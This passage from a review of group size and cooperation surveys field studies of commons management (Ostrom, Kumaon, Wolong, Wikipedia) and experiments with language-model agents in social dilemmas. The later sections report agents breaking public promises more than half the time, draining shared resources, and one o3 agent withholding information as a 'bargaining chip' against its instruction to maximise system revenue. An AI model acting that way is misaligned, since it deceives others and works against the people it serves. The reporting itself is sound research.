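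Unequal endowments can also help cooperation if the contributions of people who have more also achieve more. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Oliver Hauser and colleagues studied this with a model of repeated play and an experiment with pairs of people who differed in both endowment and productivity. In the model, extreme inequality prevented cooperation, but some inequality of endowments could be necessary for cooperation when partners differed in productivity. In the experiment, total earnings were highest when the more productive partner had the larger endowment, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive partner had it.

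A game between two partners who share the proceeds equally illustrates the logic. Each unit from the more productive partner becomes 1.8 units, and each unit from the other becomes 1.2. They get back 0.9 and 0.6 of what they put in, so both are tempted to withhold, the less productive one more strongly. The table gives the discount factor both need to keep contributing everything under the threat of permanent retaliation.

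| Endowment of the more productive partner | Endowment of the other | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | none is high enough |

Giving the more productive partner twice as much makes cooperation easier, because the less productive partner, who is more tempted to defect, now has less to withhold and more to lose. In the last row, the rich partner contributes 10 units and receives only 9.6 even when both cooperate, so the threat of losing the other's contribution gives the rich partner no reason to cooperate.

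These experiments do not test whether larger groups benefit from being more likely to include someone with unusually high stakes. The experimenters decided how much each member received and did not compare small unequal groups with large ones. In the groups studied by Tavoni and colleagues, early generosity by rich members accompanied success, but the experiments do not show whether it would still persuade others in a group of a hundred, where one person's contribution is a much smaller part of the target.

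## Field studies of shared resources and online communities

In an experiment, the researcher decides how many people take part and what each can see, but villagers who share a forest or a canal have to decide this themselves. Anyone who watches for rule-breakers loses working time. Some villages have managed shared resources this way for centuries.

### What long-lived commons share

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how users manage shared resources themselves in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Her successful cases included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and she compared them with systems that had failed. She limited the study to common-pool resources that affected 50 to 15,000 people. At the time, many economists assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless a private owner or the state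 controlled it.

In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom describes looking for specific rules that all the successful systems had adopted. After weeks of reading and statistical analysis, she had found none. The systems shared more general features, which she summarised in eight design principles. Four of these bear directly on group size: clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, graduated sanctions and nested units.

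When boundaries are clear, everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. This limits the number of users and reassures members that strangers will not take what they leave. But a boundary works only if people know about it. In a farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80% of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its limits, although many maps and brochures showed both.

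In successful systems, the monitors are users or answer to them. In some places members take turns, and in others they pay guards from a common fund. Ostrom cites Coleman and Steed's analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and forests were in better condition where they did.

Sanctions start small and increase with repeated or serious offences. The first fine is often smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, so Ostrom concluded that it works mainly as information. It shows the offender that others have noticed, and it shows conditional cooperators that somebody is checking. Small fines also suit large groups, where honest mistakes are frequent and retaliation by everybody would soon end cooperation.

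Large systems tend to consist of smaller ones, an arrangement Ostrom called nested enterprises. For example, farmers along one irrigation channel divide its water among themselves, and a larger body divides the water between channels. Nesting greatly reduces the work of monitoring. If 1,000 farmers all watched one another, there would be 499,500 pairs of farmers. With 20 channels of 50 farmers each, there are 24,500 pairs of farmers within the channels and 190 pairs of channels.

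Ostrom's student Michael Cox checked the principles against 33 studies by other researchers. He rated 24 as moderately or highly supportive and one as strongly negative. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, extended the check to 91 studies and again found good support. They also split three of the principles in two, as *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* reports. One was the principle on boundaries, because a group can have clear membership without a fixed territory. African herders, for instance, may graze their animals on a neighbouring group's land when their own has had too little rain, but the neighbours keep priority there.

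Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, compared 69 cases and found that how much each principle matters depends on the resource. Clear limits on membership mattered more for mobile resources such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for stationary resources such as forests.

Most of this evidence concerns whether the principles accompany success, and little of it shows whether small groups outperform large ones. Some critics thought Ostrom should have included small group size in her list. She replied that size helps determine whether users organise at all, while the principles are meant to explain why some organisations last and others fail.

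### Who can afford a guard

For *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001), Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal studied 28 forest councils in Kumaon, a region of the Indian Himalaya where villagers manage communal forests and may hire a guard to catch people who cut wood or fodder illegally. Medium-sized groups were more likely than small or large ones to provide this monitoring.

Their explanation begins with a guard being a lumpy cost, meaning that a group must pay most of it or get very little protection. If a guard works only two days a week, wood thieves soon learn which days the forest is unguarded. A small group may be unable to raise a full wage even if every household pays. A large group has enough households but, as Olson would have expected, has more trouble collecting from them.

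Suppose a guard costs 6,000 rupees a year and each household owes 200. A village of 20 households where 90% pay collects 3,600 rupees, a village of 100 where half pay collects 10,000, and a village of 180 where 10% pay collects 3,600, so only the village of 100 can hire a guard. The best size depends on the guard's wage and on how quickly the share of households that pay falls as villages grow. Two small villages could also share a guard if their forests were close together.

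Yang and colleagues, whose own study in China appears below, object that this research plotted monitoring against group size without controlling for other factors. It would have been hard to control for many with only 28 councils. For example, medium-sized villages might have had richer forests or better access to paid work, either of which would make a guard easier to fund.

The two parts of the explanation may not apply equally to software. A program that analyses the request logs of a shared web service is a lumpy cost too, since a partly built program is of little use. But a service that already charges for each request can add the cost of monitoring to the price, so collecting the money need not become harder as the number of users grows.

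### Household patrols in a panda reserve

Villages choose whether to hire guards and can often influence who belongs to the group. In 2001, the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan began paying households to protect the forest from illegal logging. Its managers assigned about 1,100 households to parcels, in groups of 1 to 16, and households could not choose their parcel or their partners. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) used these assignments to study the effect of group size in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*.

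Each group organised its own patrols. The managers inspected the parcels twice a year and, if they found illegal activity, reduced the payment to every household in the group. Members could avoid this shared penalty by reporting the lawbreaker, and the managers also gave cash rewards for reports.

In a survey of 156 households, those in groups of eight or nine spent the most time monitoring, at 9.2 working days a year per household. Satellite maps of 151 parcels showed a similar pattern in forest cover. With other factors held at their averages, parcels monitored by nine households gained 15.8% in forest cover between 2001 and 2007. The fitted equation implies gains of only about 10% for parcels monitored by one household or by sixteen. Only two parcels had groups of 15 or 16, but the peak remained when Yang and colleagues excluded them.

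Total effort can rise even when effort per household falls. Nine households that each work 9.2 days supply about 83 days. If a tenth joined and each household worked 9 days, the total would rise to 90. Large groups in Wolong may therefore have patrolled more in total than groups of nine, even though each household did less and the estimated forest gain was smaller.

Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposed effects. Households in larger groups were more likely to free-ride, which here means doing no monitoring. But larger groups were more likely to punish members who free-rode, apparently because more relationships were at risk if members quarreled. In data on 113 households, each additional household directly raised the probability of free-riding by 15% and strengthened enforcement by 10%. Strong enforcement reduced free-riding by 52%.

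Multiplying the last two estimates suggests that extra enforcement offset a little over a third of the extra free-riding. This calculation assumes that both effects are constant, in which case free-riding would rise steadily with group size and the two effects alone could not produce a peak. A peak would appear if enforcement increased quickly as small groups grew, then levelled off while free-riding kept rising. Yang and colleagues propose a shift like this but did not estimate it separately.

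The managers assigned the groups, but not at random. They gave larger groups remote parcels and slightly higher payments. Yang and colleagues found that distance and payment each had a linear relationship with effort, which would not explain a peak at medium group sizes. They also expect the best size to differ elsewhere, because Wolong is a showcase reserve with unusually generous funding for payments and inspections.

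### Who goes on patrol

Members of the same group can differ greatly in how much monitoring they do. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used a public goods experiment to measure whether members would match another person's contributions, then combined the results with survey answers about time spent monitoring and measurements of the forest.

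The share of conditional cooperators varied widely between groups, and forests were in better condition where that share was larger. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol. On patrol they can find out whether others are contributing, which helps them keep cooperating. But patrols benefit members who stay at home too, so members can leave the patrolling to others, a form of second-order free-riding.

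The direction of causation is uncertain, since people may become more cooperative after years in a group that works well. To address this, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* accounts for earlier differences between groups and for the fact that groups do not form at random. It found that enforcement by members depends on having enough cooperative people to carry it out. Members of groups with both rules and cooperators spent much more time monitoring, expected more of others and contributed more.

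Yang and colleagues list the 2010 Ethiopian study among those that found no significant effect of group size. If success depends mainly on the mix of members, size may matter mostly through its effect on that mix. If one person in three is a conditional cooperator and groups form at random, about 13% of groups of five will have no conditional cooperators and 21% will have a majority. Almost no groups of thirty will lack conditional cooperators, but in only about 4% will they make up at least half the members. Large groups would therefore be more alike, with fewer that have nobody willing to patrol and fewer that are exceptionally cooperative.

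### Unequal members

Olson expected inequality to help groups, because a member with a large enough stake might provide the good for everyone. Field studies only partly support this. In Pranab Bardhan's survey of 48 irrigation communities in South India, published in 2000, cooperation was generally lower where landholdings were more unequal. Ostrom's principles suggest one reason. In long-lasting systems, those who take more of the resource usually contribute more to its upkeep. When some members benefit a lot and contribute little, the rest come to see the rules as unfair and stop following them. This is more likely if a local elite makes the rules.

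Inequality may help a group build a shared resource but then make it harder to get its members to follow the rules. A large landowner may be willing to pay for a canal alone, but an irrigation system also needs every farmer to wait their turn for water, and the landowner's money cannot replace that restraint.

In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed the evidence from an international network of forest researchers. They found that some differences between members did not hinder some forms of collective action. Rules can reduce or compensate for these differences, for example by charging poorer households less or giving distant ones a different kind of membership. George Varughese and Ostrom had likewise found, in a study of 18 forest user groups in Nepal, that differences in wealth and location were poor predictors of how much a group's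 members did together.

Unequal power can also change who does the monitoring. In Wolong, households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54% less labour on monitoring than households with weak ties, other things being equal. Powerful households may be leaving the work to others, but Yang and colleagues suggest that their standing deters people from logging on their parcels, so these households need to patrol less. The staff who investigate illegal logging come from outside the reserve, and the researchers knew of no case in which these staff had ignored an offence. Neighbours may still have been reluctant to press a well-connected household to do its share.

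### When groups choose their size

Poteete and Ostrom also concluded that group size has no uniform effect on collective action. Researchers define group size in different ways, its effect may rise and then fall, and the rules a group adopts can change that effect. Two villages of 200 households face different problems if only one has paid guards and separate neighbourhood committees. Size may also be as much a result of success as a cause of it, since people join groups that manage their forests well and leave those that don't.

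Communities can also limit their own growth. *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* (Atlas of Science) describes research on hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that owned forests and pastures collectively. Between the 13th and 19th centuries the region's population more than doubled, but average community size hardly changed, because communities that grew too large split into two or more. Communities were of similar size whether they managed forest or pasture, so the limit may have had more to do with governing people than with the resource. A survey at any one date would have found few very large communities and might have underestimated how badly large groups do.

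Leaving out groups that collapsed can distort a comparison even more. Suppose 100 small groups and 100 large ones begin to manage forests. Ten of the small groups and 60 of the large ones soon break up. Years later, a researcher visits the survivors and finds healthy forests in 60% of the small groups and 80% of the large ones, so large groups appear to do better. But of the original 100 groups of each size, 54 small ones succeeded and only 32 large ones did. Ostrom reduced this problem by including failures, though she could study only those that someone had documented.

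The studies also measure success differently. Ostrom looked at whether institutions lasted, Agrawal and Goyal at whether groups provided monitoring, and Rustagi and colleagues at the condition of the forest. A long-lasting institution may serve mainly its elite, and a village with a guard may still lose trees. The peaks in Kumaon and Wolong are therefore only loosely comparable and do not point to one best group size. The evidence for a peak from laboratory experiments is also mixed.

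### The blocking of Chinese Wikipedia

Studying an outside event that changes a group's size avoids some of these problems. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to Wikipedia from the mainland for about a year. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit the Chinese-language edition, but they lost many of their fellow editors and readers. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) compared what the remaining contributors did before and after the block.

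After the loss, the remaining contributors reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. They might have contributed more to make up for the loss if they had cared only about having a good encyclopedia. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to the social benefits of contributing, such as recognition from others, which grow with the number of people in the community. Contributors who appeared to value these benefits more reduced their contributions more, which supports this explanation.

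However, the block changed more than the size of the community. It removed readers and editors together, so the study cannot easily show which loss mattered. Editors who mainly corrected or extended other people's articles would also have had less to work on. And losing familiar collaborators may discourage people more than belonging to a community that was always small.

Even so, the Wikipedia result fits the laboratory finding that people often give more in larger groups when each member's benefit from a contribution stays the same. An encyclopedia article is just as useful to each reader when more people read it. Users of a busy web service, however, must divide its capacity, so the Wikipedia result gives little reason to expect them to show more restraint as their numbers grow.

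The editors were also less anonymous than the size of the site suggests. Many never met, but registered editors keep their usernames, and anyone can look up what an account has written, so thanks and criticism can reach the person who earned them. Without lasting names, contributors would still have more readers in a larger community, but they would find it much harder to gain recognition.

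## Experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas

Villages and websites differ in many ways besides size, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size by comparing them. Experiments with AI agents avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can fill a group with copies of one model, run it many times and change one thing between runs. Most of these experiments use only four or five agents, so they show how often cooperation fails in small groups but not what happens as numbers grow.

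### Groups of four and five

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent.

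Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment over 12 simulated months and confirmed the original pattern. Groups running on GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4o kept fish in the lake all year, while groups running on weaker models emptied it within two months. In a group running on GPT-4o-mini, the five agents each took 20 tons in the first month, dividing the whole stock equally and leaving nothing to regrow. When told in the prompt that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, agents running on the same model fished sustainably for all 12 months.

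Mixed groups did well only if careful fishers clearly outnumbered careless ones. Four agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and one on GPT-4o-mini preserved the lake in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents among the five, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, none got past the first month.

These models are now old, but newer ones can also ruin a resource they depend on. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent managed the electricity of one user, who needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had a surplus of 7.25 during the day. If nobody cut back, the group needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from a shared reserve. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's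 future capacity. The agents could not communicate or see one another's choices.

The groups preserved the reserve almost perfectly when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round. They emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could replace at most 9.2, on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. The agents could have prevented this by each saving only about half a kilowatt-hour a night. Instead, they ran short later and had to rely on the grid.

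Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 but would drain it with 0.90, much as the models did. The agents therefore did worse than far-sighted selfish users would have. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the problem for the Gemini model but did not help the other two.

### From four agents to 256

Querying a language model in every round becomes expensive with hundreds of agents. Willis and colleagues instead had each model write its strategies in advance. The model described a strategy in ordinary language, then turned the description into a short program, and the programs played the games. This also lets a developer inspect a strategy before using it.

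Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" strategies and 512 "selfish" ones for each of three games (the public goods game, the collective-risk dilemma and the common-pool resource), for a total of 9,216 programs. The prompts for collective strategies used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and those for selfish strategies used words such as "opportunistic".

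Given the same request, the models wrote programs that behaved differently. Willis and colleagues tested the programs against every possible sequence of choices by three other players over seven rounds. In the public goods game, collective programs from Claude and GPT cooperated about two thirds of the time, compared with 39% for Gemini's. On average, Gemini's programs were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to requiring only one to have cooperated. Selfish programs cooperated 8% to 14% of the time.

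The researchers then mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, the welfare of groups using Claude's or GPT's programs collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. In the collective-risk dilemma, groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew. In the common-pool game, all-collective groups using Claude's or GPT's programs did well at every size. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mix, but in groups of 64 even an all-collective group reached a welfare efficiency of only 0.5. Large groups can therefore cooperate if enough users ask for it, but a strategy that works well in a small group may fail in a larger one.

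### When users copy those who earn more

Users can also switch assistants. To study the effect of payoff-based imitation, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the simulation placed users in random groups until each had played at least four games. Each user was then paired with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. Users also occasionally switched at random. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations.

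| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score in the collective-risk game is about what a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes, so these groups almost never reached their target.

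Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because they are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. Members of such groups earn a lot, so other users copy them. If half the population is cooperative, a random group of 4 is all cooperators one time in 16, while the chance for a group of 64 is about one in 18 quintillion.

Cooperators that always contributed would not come out ahead just because chance sometimes gave them good partners. In the public goods game, a player loses by every contribution it makes, so one that always contributes earns less on average than a defector. A cooperator can come out ahead only if it keeps cooperating in good groups and stops in bad ones.

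Suppose conditional cooperators contribute in the first of 20 rounds and continue only while everyone else does. In a group of four, contributing in the first round leaves a player half a unit worse off than defecting. But if all four are conditional cooperators, each gains an extra unit per round for the remaining 19 rounds. When half the population follows this rule, a conditional cooperator has a one-in-eight chance of being grouped with three others, and it earns 22.6 units on average, compared with 20.8 for a defector. Conditional cooperators do better than defectors once they make up 30% of the population, but in groups of 64 they would have to make up 95%.

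A more tolerant rule would keep more groups cooperating, but the defectors in those groups would then earn more than the cooperators.

Users played a minimum number of games before comparing their earnings, and raising that minimum from 4 to 16 changed welfare efficiency by at most two percentage points. Making users more or less responsive to differences in earnings had a larger effect, but groups of 64 always did much worse than groups of 4.

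Welfare was sometimes high even when few users asked for cooperation. In the common-pool game with groups of four, when users responded more strongly to differences in earnings, the share of collective users fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which preserved the resource in groups of that size.

### Group size or a falling own return?

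These simulations do not isolate the effect of group size, because the incentives changed with it. In the public goods game, the multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributor's return on its own contribution fell as the group grew. In the collective-risk game, the target rose with the group, and in the common-pool game, more users shared the benefit of any one agent's restraint. In experiments with people that held the contributor's return fixed, larger groups generally contributed at least as much as smaller ones.

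The example of conditional cooperators gives a rough idea of how much each member's return on its own contribution matters. If that return stays at 0.5 per unit, as in a group of four, full cooperation in a group of 64 gives each member 32 units per round instead of 2. Conditional cooperators would then need to make up 89% of the population instead of 95%, still far more than the 30% needed in groups of four. Under this strict rule, the difficulty is mostly that a fully cooperative group has to form by chance. Programs that tolerate some defection could respond differently.

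No experiment with language-model agents appears to have varied group size while holding fixed the return each agent gets per unit it contributes. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) used public goods games with groups of 3 to 10 agents. Its sample prompts set the multiplier at 2 for groups of both 5 and 8, so that return falls from 0.4 in the smaller group to 0.25 in the larger one.

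Muralidharan, Kwak and An (*Behavior is Not Enough*, 2026) used groups of four with an own return of 0.4 in their main experiments and varied group size only in supplementary runs. After each round they asked the agents what members typically contributed and what they ought to contribute. The agents tended to move their next contributions towards their answers. In people, beliefs about what others will do account for most of the effect of group size. Comparing the agents' answers across groups of different sizes would be a useful test of whether the same is true for them.

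### Contributions that barely respond to risk

The programs in the study by Willis and colleagues could react to other players but could not revise their own rules. An agent that decides anew each round might adapt more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested this in a collective-risk dilemma with six players. Each started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability *p*.

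An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. Meeting the target this way leaves each player with 20 units for certain, while contributing nothing leaves an average of 40 × (1 – *p*). A group that cares only about average earnings should therefore contribute nothing when the risk *p* is below 50% and just enough to meet the target when it is above 50%.

The table shows how groups of six copies of the same model played. The "goal stated" column comes from a version of the prompt in which players were told that only their own final cash payoff mattered.

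| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Contribution at zero risk, goal stated | Games that reached the target, all risk levels | Average payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

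Every model except Grok contributed roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk, whether 10% or 100%. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when doing so cost them money and helped nobody. Human groups playing by the same rules had reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

The models' answers to questions did not predict what they would do. When the researchers asked separately which of two plans paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed.

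Grok's groups always reached the target but kept contributing afterward, and the success rate does not reflect this waste. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 units per round and then nothing in the last round, so their groups missed a target they would have reached by repeating their previous contribution.

When agents split the target exactly equally, one agent's shortfall can make the whole group miss it. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The risk of failure would grow with group size. When its group was exactly one round of equal contributions short of the target, Gemini failed to make the last contribution 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a group that needed every final contribution would fail 0.6% of the time with six agents and 23% of the time with 256.

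Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found similar rigidity in Qwen 2.5, a family of small models. In repeated public goods games with groups of four, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whereas people's contributions usually decline. In some cases, larger groups of people cooperate less mainly because their contributions decline faster. Agents with fixed behaviour would not show that effect, though a change of model or prompt could still make them contribute less.

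### Broken promises in groups of three to ten

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents keep public promises in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They told an agent what it and the other players had announced they would do, then let it choose its action privately. Across nine models and six one-round games, the agents broke their promises 56.6% of the time. The rate was 56.7% in groups of three, 56.0% in groups of four and 57.1% in groups of five.

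Three of the games offered only two actions, which made it practical to test groups of up to ten. None showed a clear trend across the full range of group sizes. The largest change came in a game about a bar that people enjoy only if fewer than half of them go, where agents broke their promises in 70% of cases with three players and in about 64% with ten.

Promise-keeping varied far more between models than between group sizes. In the public goods game, players announced contributions of 0 to 5 tokens. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of theirs at each size. A player that never contributed would break the same share, because one announcement in six was to contribute nothing.

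Cooperation may have changed even though the rate of broken promises stayed steady, because an agent that had announced it would not volunteer could break its promise by volunteering. The experimenters also wrote the announcements, and each agent played alone against a list of what others had supposedly promised, whereas members of a large group would normally be less certain what to expect from one another. Ten agents are also far fewer than the 64 with which Willis and colleagues found such low welfare.

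### Larger groups and larger populations

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* also used the payoffs from its experiments to simulate agents copying those who earn more. It kept each game at six players and varied the size of the population. A larger population could help cooperation, which seems at first to contradict the results of Willis and colleagues.

In a population of six, all the agents play in the same group. An agent that contributes less than the others keeps more on average, whether or not the group reaches its target. Imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. At 90% risk, groups of the models favoured by imitation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

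In a population of 30, agents could also copy players from other tables. Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and a sixth contributes 18, so the group just misses its target. With a 90% risk of losing what they have left, the sixth player keeps 2.2 units on average and the others keep 2. An agent that looks only at this table will copy the sixth player. But at a table where all six contributed 20, each player keeps 20 units and is much better to copy.

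At 50% and 90% risk, the larger population favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly an equal share. At 10% risk, both populations favoured Qwen. The change at the higher risks appeared with as few as seven or eight agents, but it disappeared when agents responded only weakly to differences in earnings. It also depended on which models were available to copy.

Willis and colleagues varied group size in a fixed population, while *Cooperation Without Adaptation* varied population size with a fixed group size. Both results make sense if imitation helps cooperators only when some groups are noticeably more cooperative than others. The table shows the spread between random groups if half the population were cooperative, measured as the standard deviation of each group's cooperative share.

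| Study | Population | Group size | Spread, in percentage points | Result of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 512 | 4 | 25 | Welfare efficiency of 57% to 91% |
| Willis and colleagues | 512 | 64 | 6 | Welfare efficiency of 4% to 23% |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | 6 | 6 | 0 | Favours the lowest contributor |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | 30 | 6 | 19 | Favours an equal contributor at moderate and high risk |

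Adding users to one shared service could therefore make cooperation harder. Adding more services of the same small size could make it easier, provided users can compare results across services. Users who see only colleagues on the same overloaded service will notice that the greediest assistant finishes first, but if they can also see a service where every assistant holds back, they may prefer one of those assistants.

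### Would cooperative habits survive users' choices?

Whether a cooperative habit survives depends partly on how easily others can exploit it. In a group where everyone contributes exactly an equal share, a player who holds back is likely to ruin the result for itself too. In the collective-risk game of Willis and colleagues, only half the group has to contribute, and collective programs often contribute when the group does not need them to. A defector there can usually benefit without putting the result at risk. This may explain why only 18% of users still chose the collective attitude in groups of four.

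Grok 4.20's generosity made it especially vulnerable. Every other model earned more than Grok when they shared a table. At a table with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half an equal share, because the others contributed so much. If users chose assistants by earnings alone, such generosity would be unlikely to last.

Real users may also care about price, convenience or a familiar brand. Willis and colleagues did not model these preferences or the effort of switching, and they present their results as showing the direction of pressure rather than as a forecast. When they made users much less responsive to earnings, the collective share in public goods groups of 64 rose from 11% to 23%, and welfare efficiency rose from 4% to 19%. Random switching alone would have kept the collective share at about half, so even weak pressure lowered it considerably. The simulated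 agents also had no reputations and could not communicate, though both might have helped them cooperate.

Users can change an assistant's cooperative habits without changing the model, and those habits are least secure where self-interest gives players no other reason to cooperate. When prompts in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* said that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude, Gemini and GPT still contributed about 20 units at 90% risk, though Qwen's contribution fell to 10. At that level of risk, meeting the target can serve a player's own interest. A single round of the public goods game offers no such reason to contribute, and asking for selfish strategies in that game cut the cooperation rate of Claude's programs from 68% to 8%.

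Imitation can also reduce the variety of models in use. The population started with three models and two instructed attitudes, but in groups of 64, selfish programs from GPT-5.4 Mini ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk dilemma. When users responded more strongly to earnings, these shares rose to 86% and 93%.

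## Experiments on agreement, correlated choices and imitation in large AI populations

In the games discussed so far, an agent could gain by not cooperating while others did. Several experiments remove most of that incentive. Their agents have to pass on information, settle on a common choice or spread out across resources with limited capacity, and an agent that fails to do so usually gains nothing. If larger groups still struggle with these tasks, free-riding is unlikely to be the main reason.

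### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) simulates an office of ten agents, all running on the same model. The agents start with 100 pieces of information between them. Each always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents usually hold. A directory lists who has what. Over 20 rounds, an agent can request any number of pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. It keeps whatever it sends, so it loses nothing by helping. Each agent is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

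A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and handed in tasks immediately completed 204 tasks per run, while groups of agents running on OpenAI's o3 completed 34. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. The o3 groups reached 95% of the program's total when software answered all the requests, but 15% when software sent the requests and the agents had to answer them. The agents could evidently ask for information and finish tasks, but they often held back what others needed. In its private notes, one agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although holding it back did not raise the agent's own revenue. A bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output.

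Yadav and colleagues then doubled the number of agents to 20. Pipeline efficiency, which they define as the share of tasks that agents handed in once they had all the pieces, fell from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6% to 18.4% for o3. These drops greatly overstate the effect of size, because the figures for 20 agents match a different and much stricter measure. That measure is the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. The table applies it to both group sizes.

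| Model | Tasks completed, 10 agents | Tasks completed, 20 agents | Share of maximum, 10 agents | Share of maximum, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 37% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 30% | 27% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17% | 18% |
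| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 6% | 7% |

On this measure, six of the eight models did worse in the larger group, mostly by a small margin, and o3 did no worse. The decline is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1's share halved, but its results varied so much between runs that the true change could be much smaller. An agent gains nothing by withholding information at either group size, so a change in incentives cannot explain the decline. Yadav and colleagues think agents struggle to plan when they have more agents to deal with.

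### Following the majority

Some tasks require a group to make the same choice, even if it does not matter which. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) tested whether agents would do this without being asked to. Half the agents started with one meaningless label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". The simulation picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current label and asked which label it wanted to support. The prompt described the others as friends but did not mention agreement or majorities. The agents remembered nothing from earlier turns.

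Most models tended to choose the more common label. De Marzo and colleagues describe the strength of this tendency with a single number, the majority force β. If *m* is the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first label is

½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from –1 to 1. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first label, so that *m* is 0.2. An agent chooses that label with probability 0.5 if β is 0, 0.6 if β is 1 and 0.77 if β is 3.

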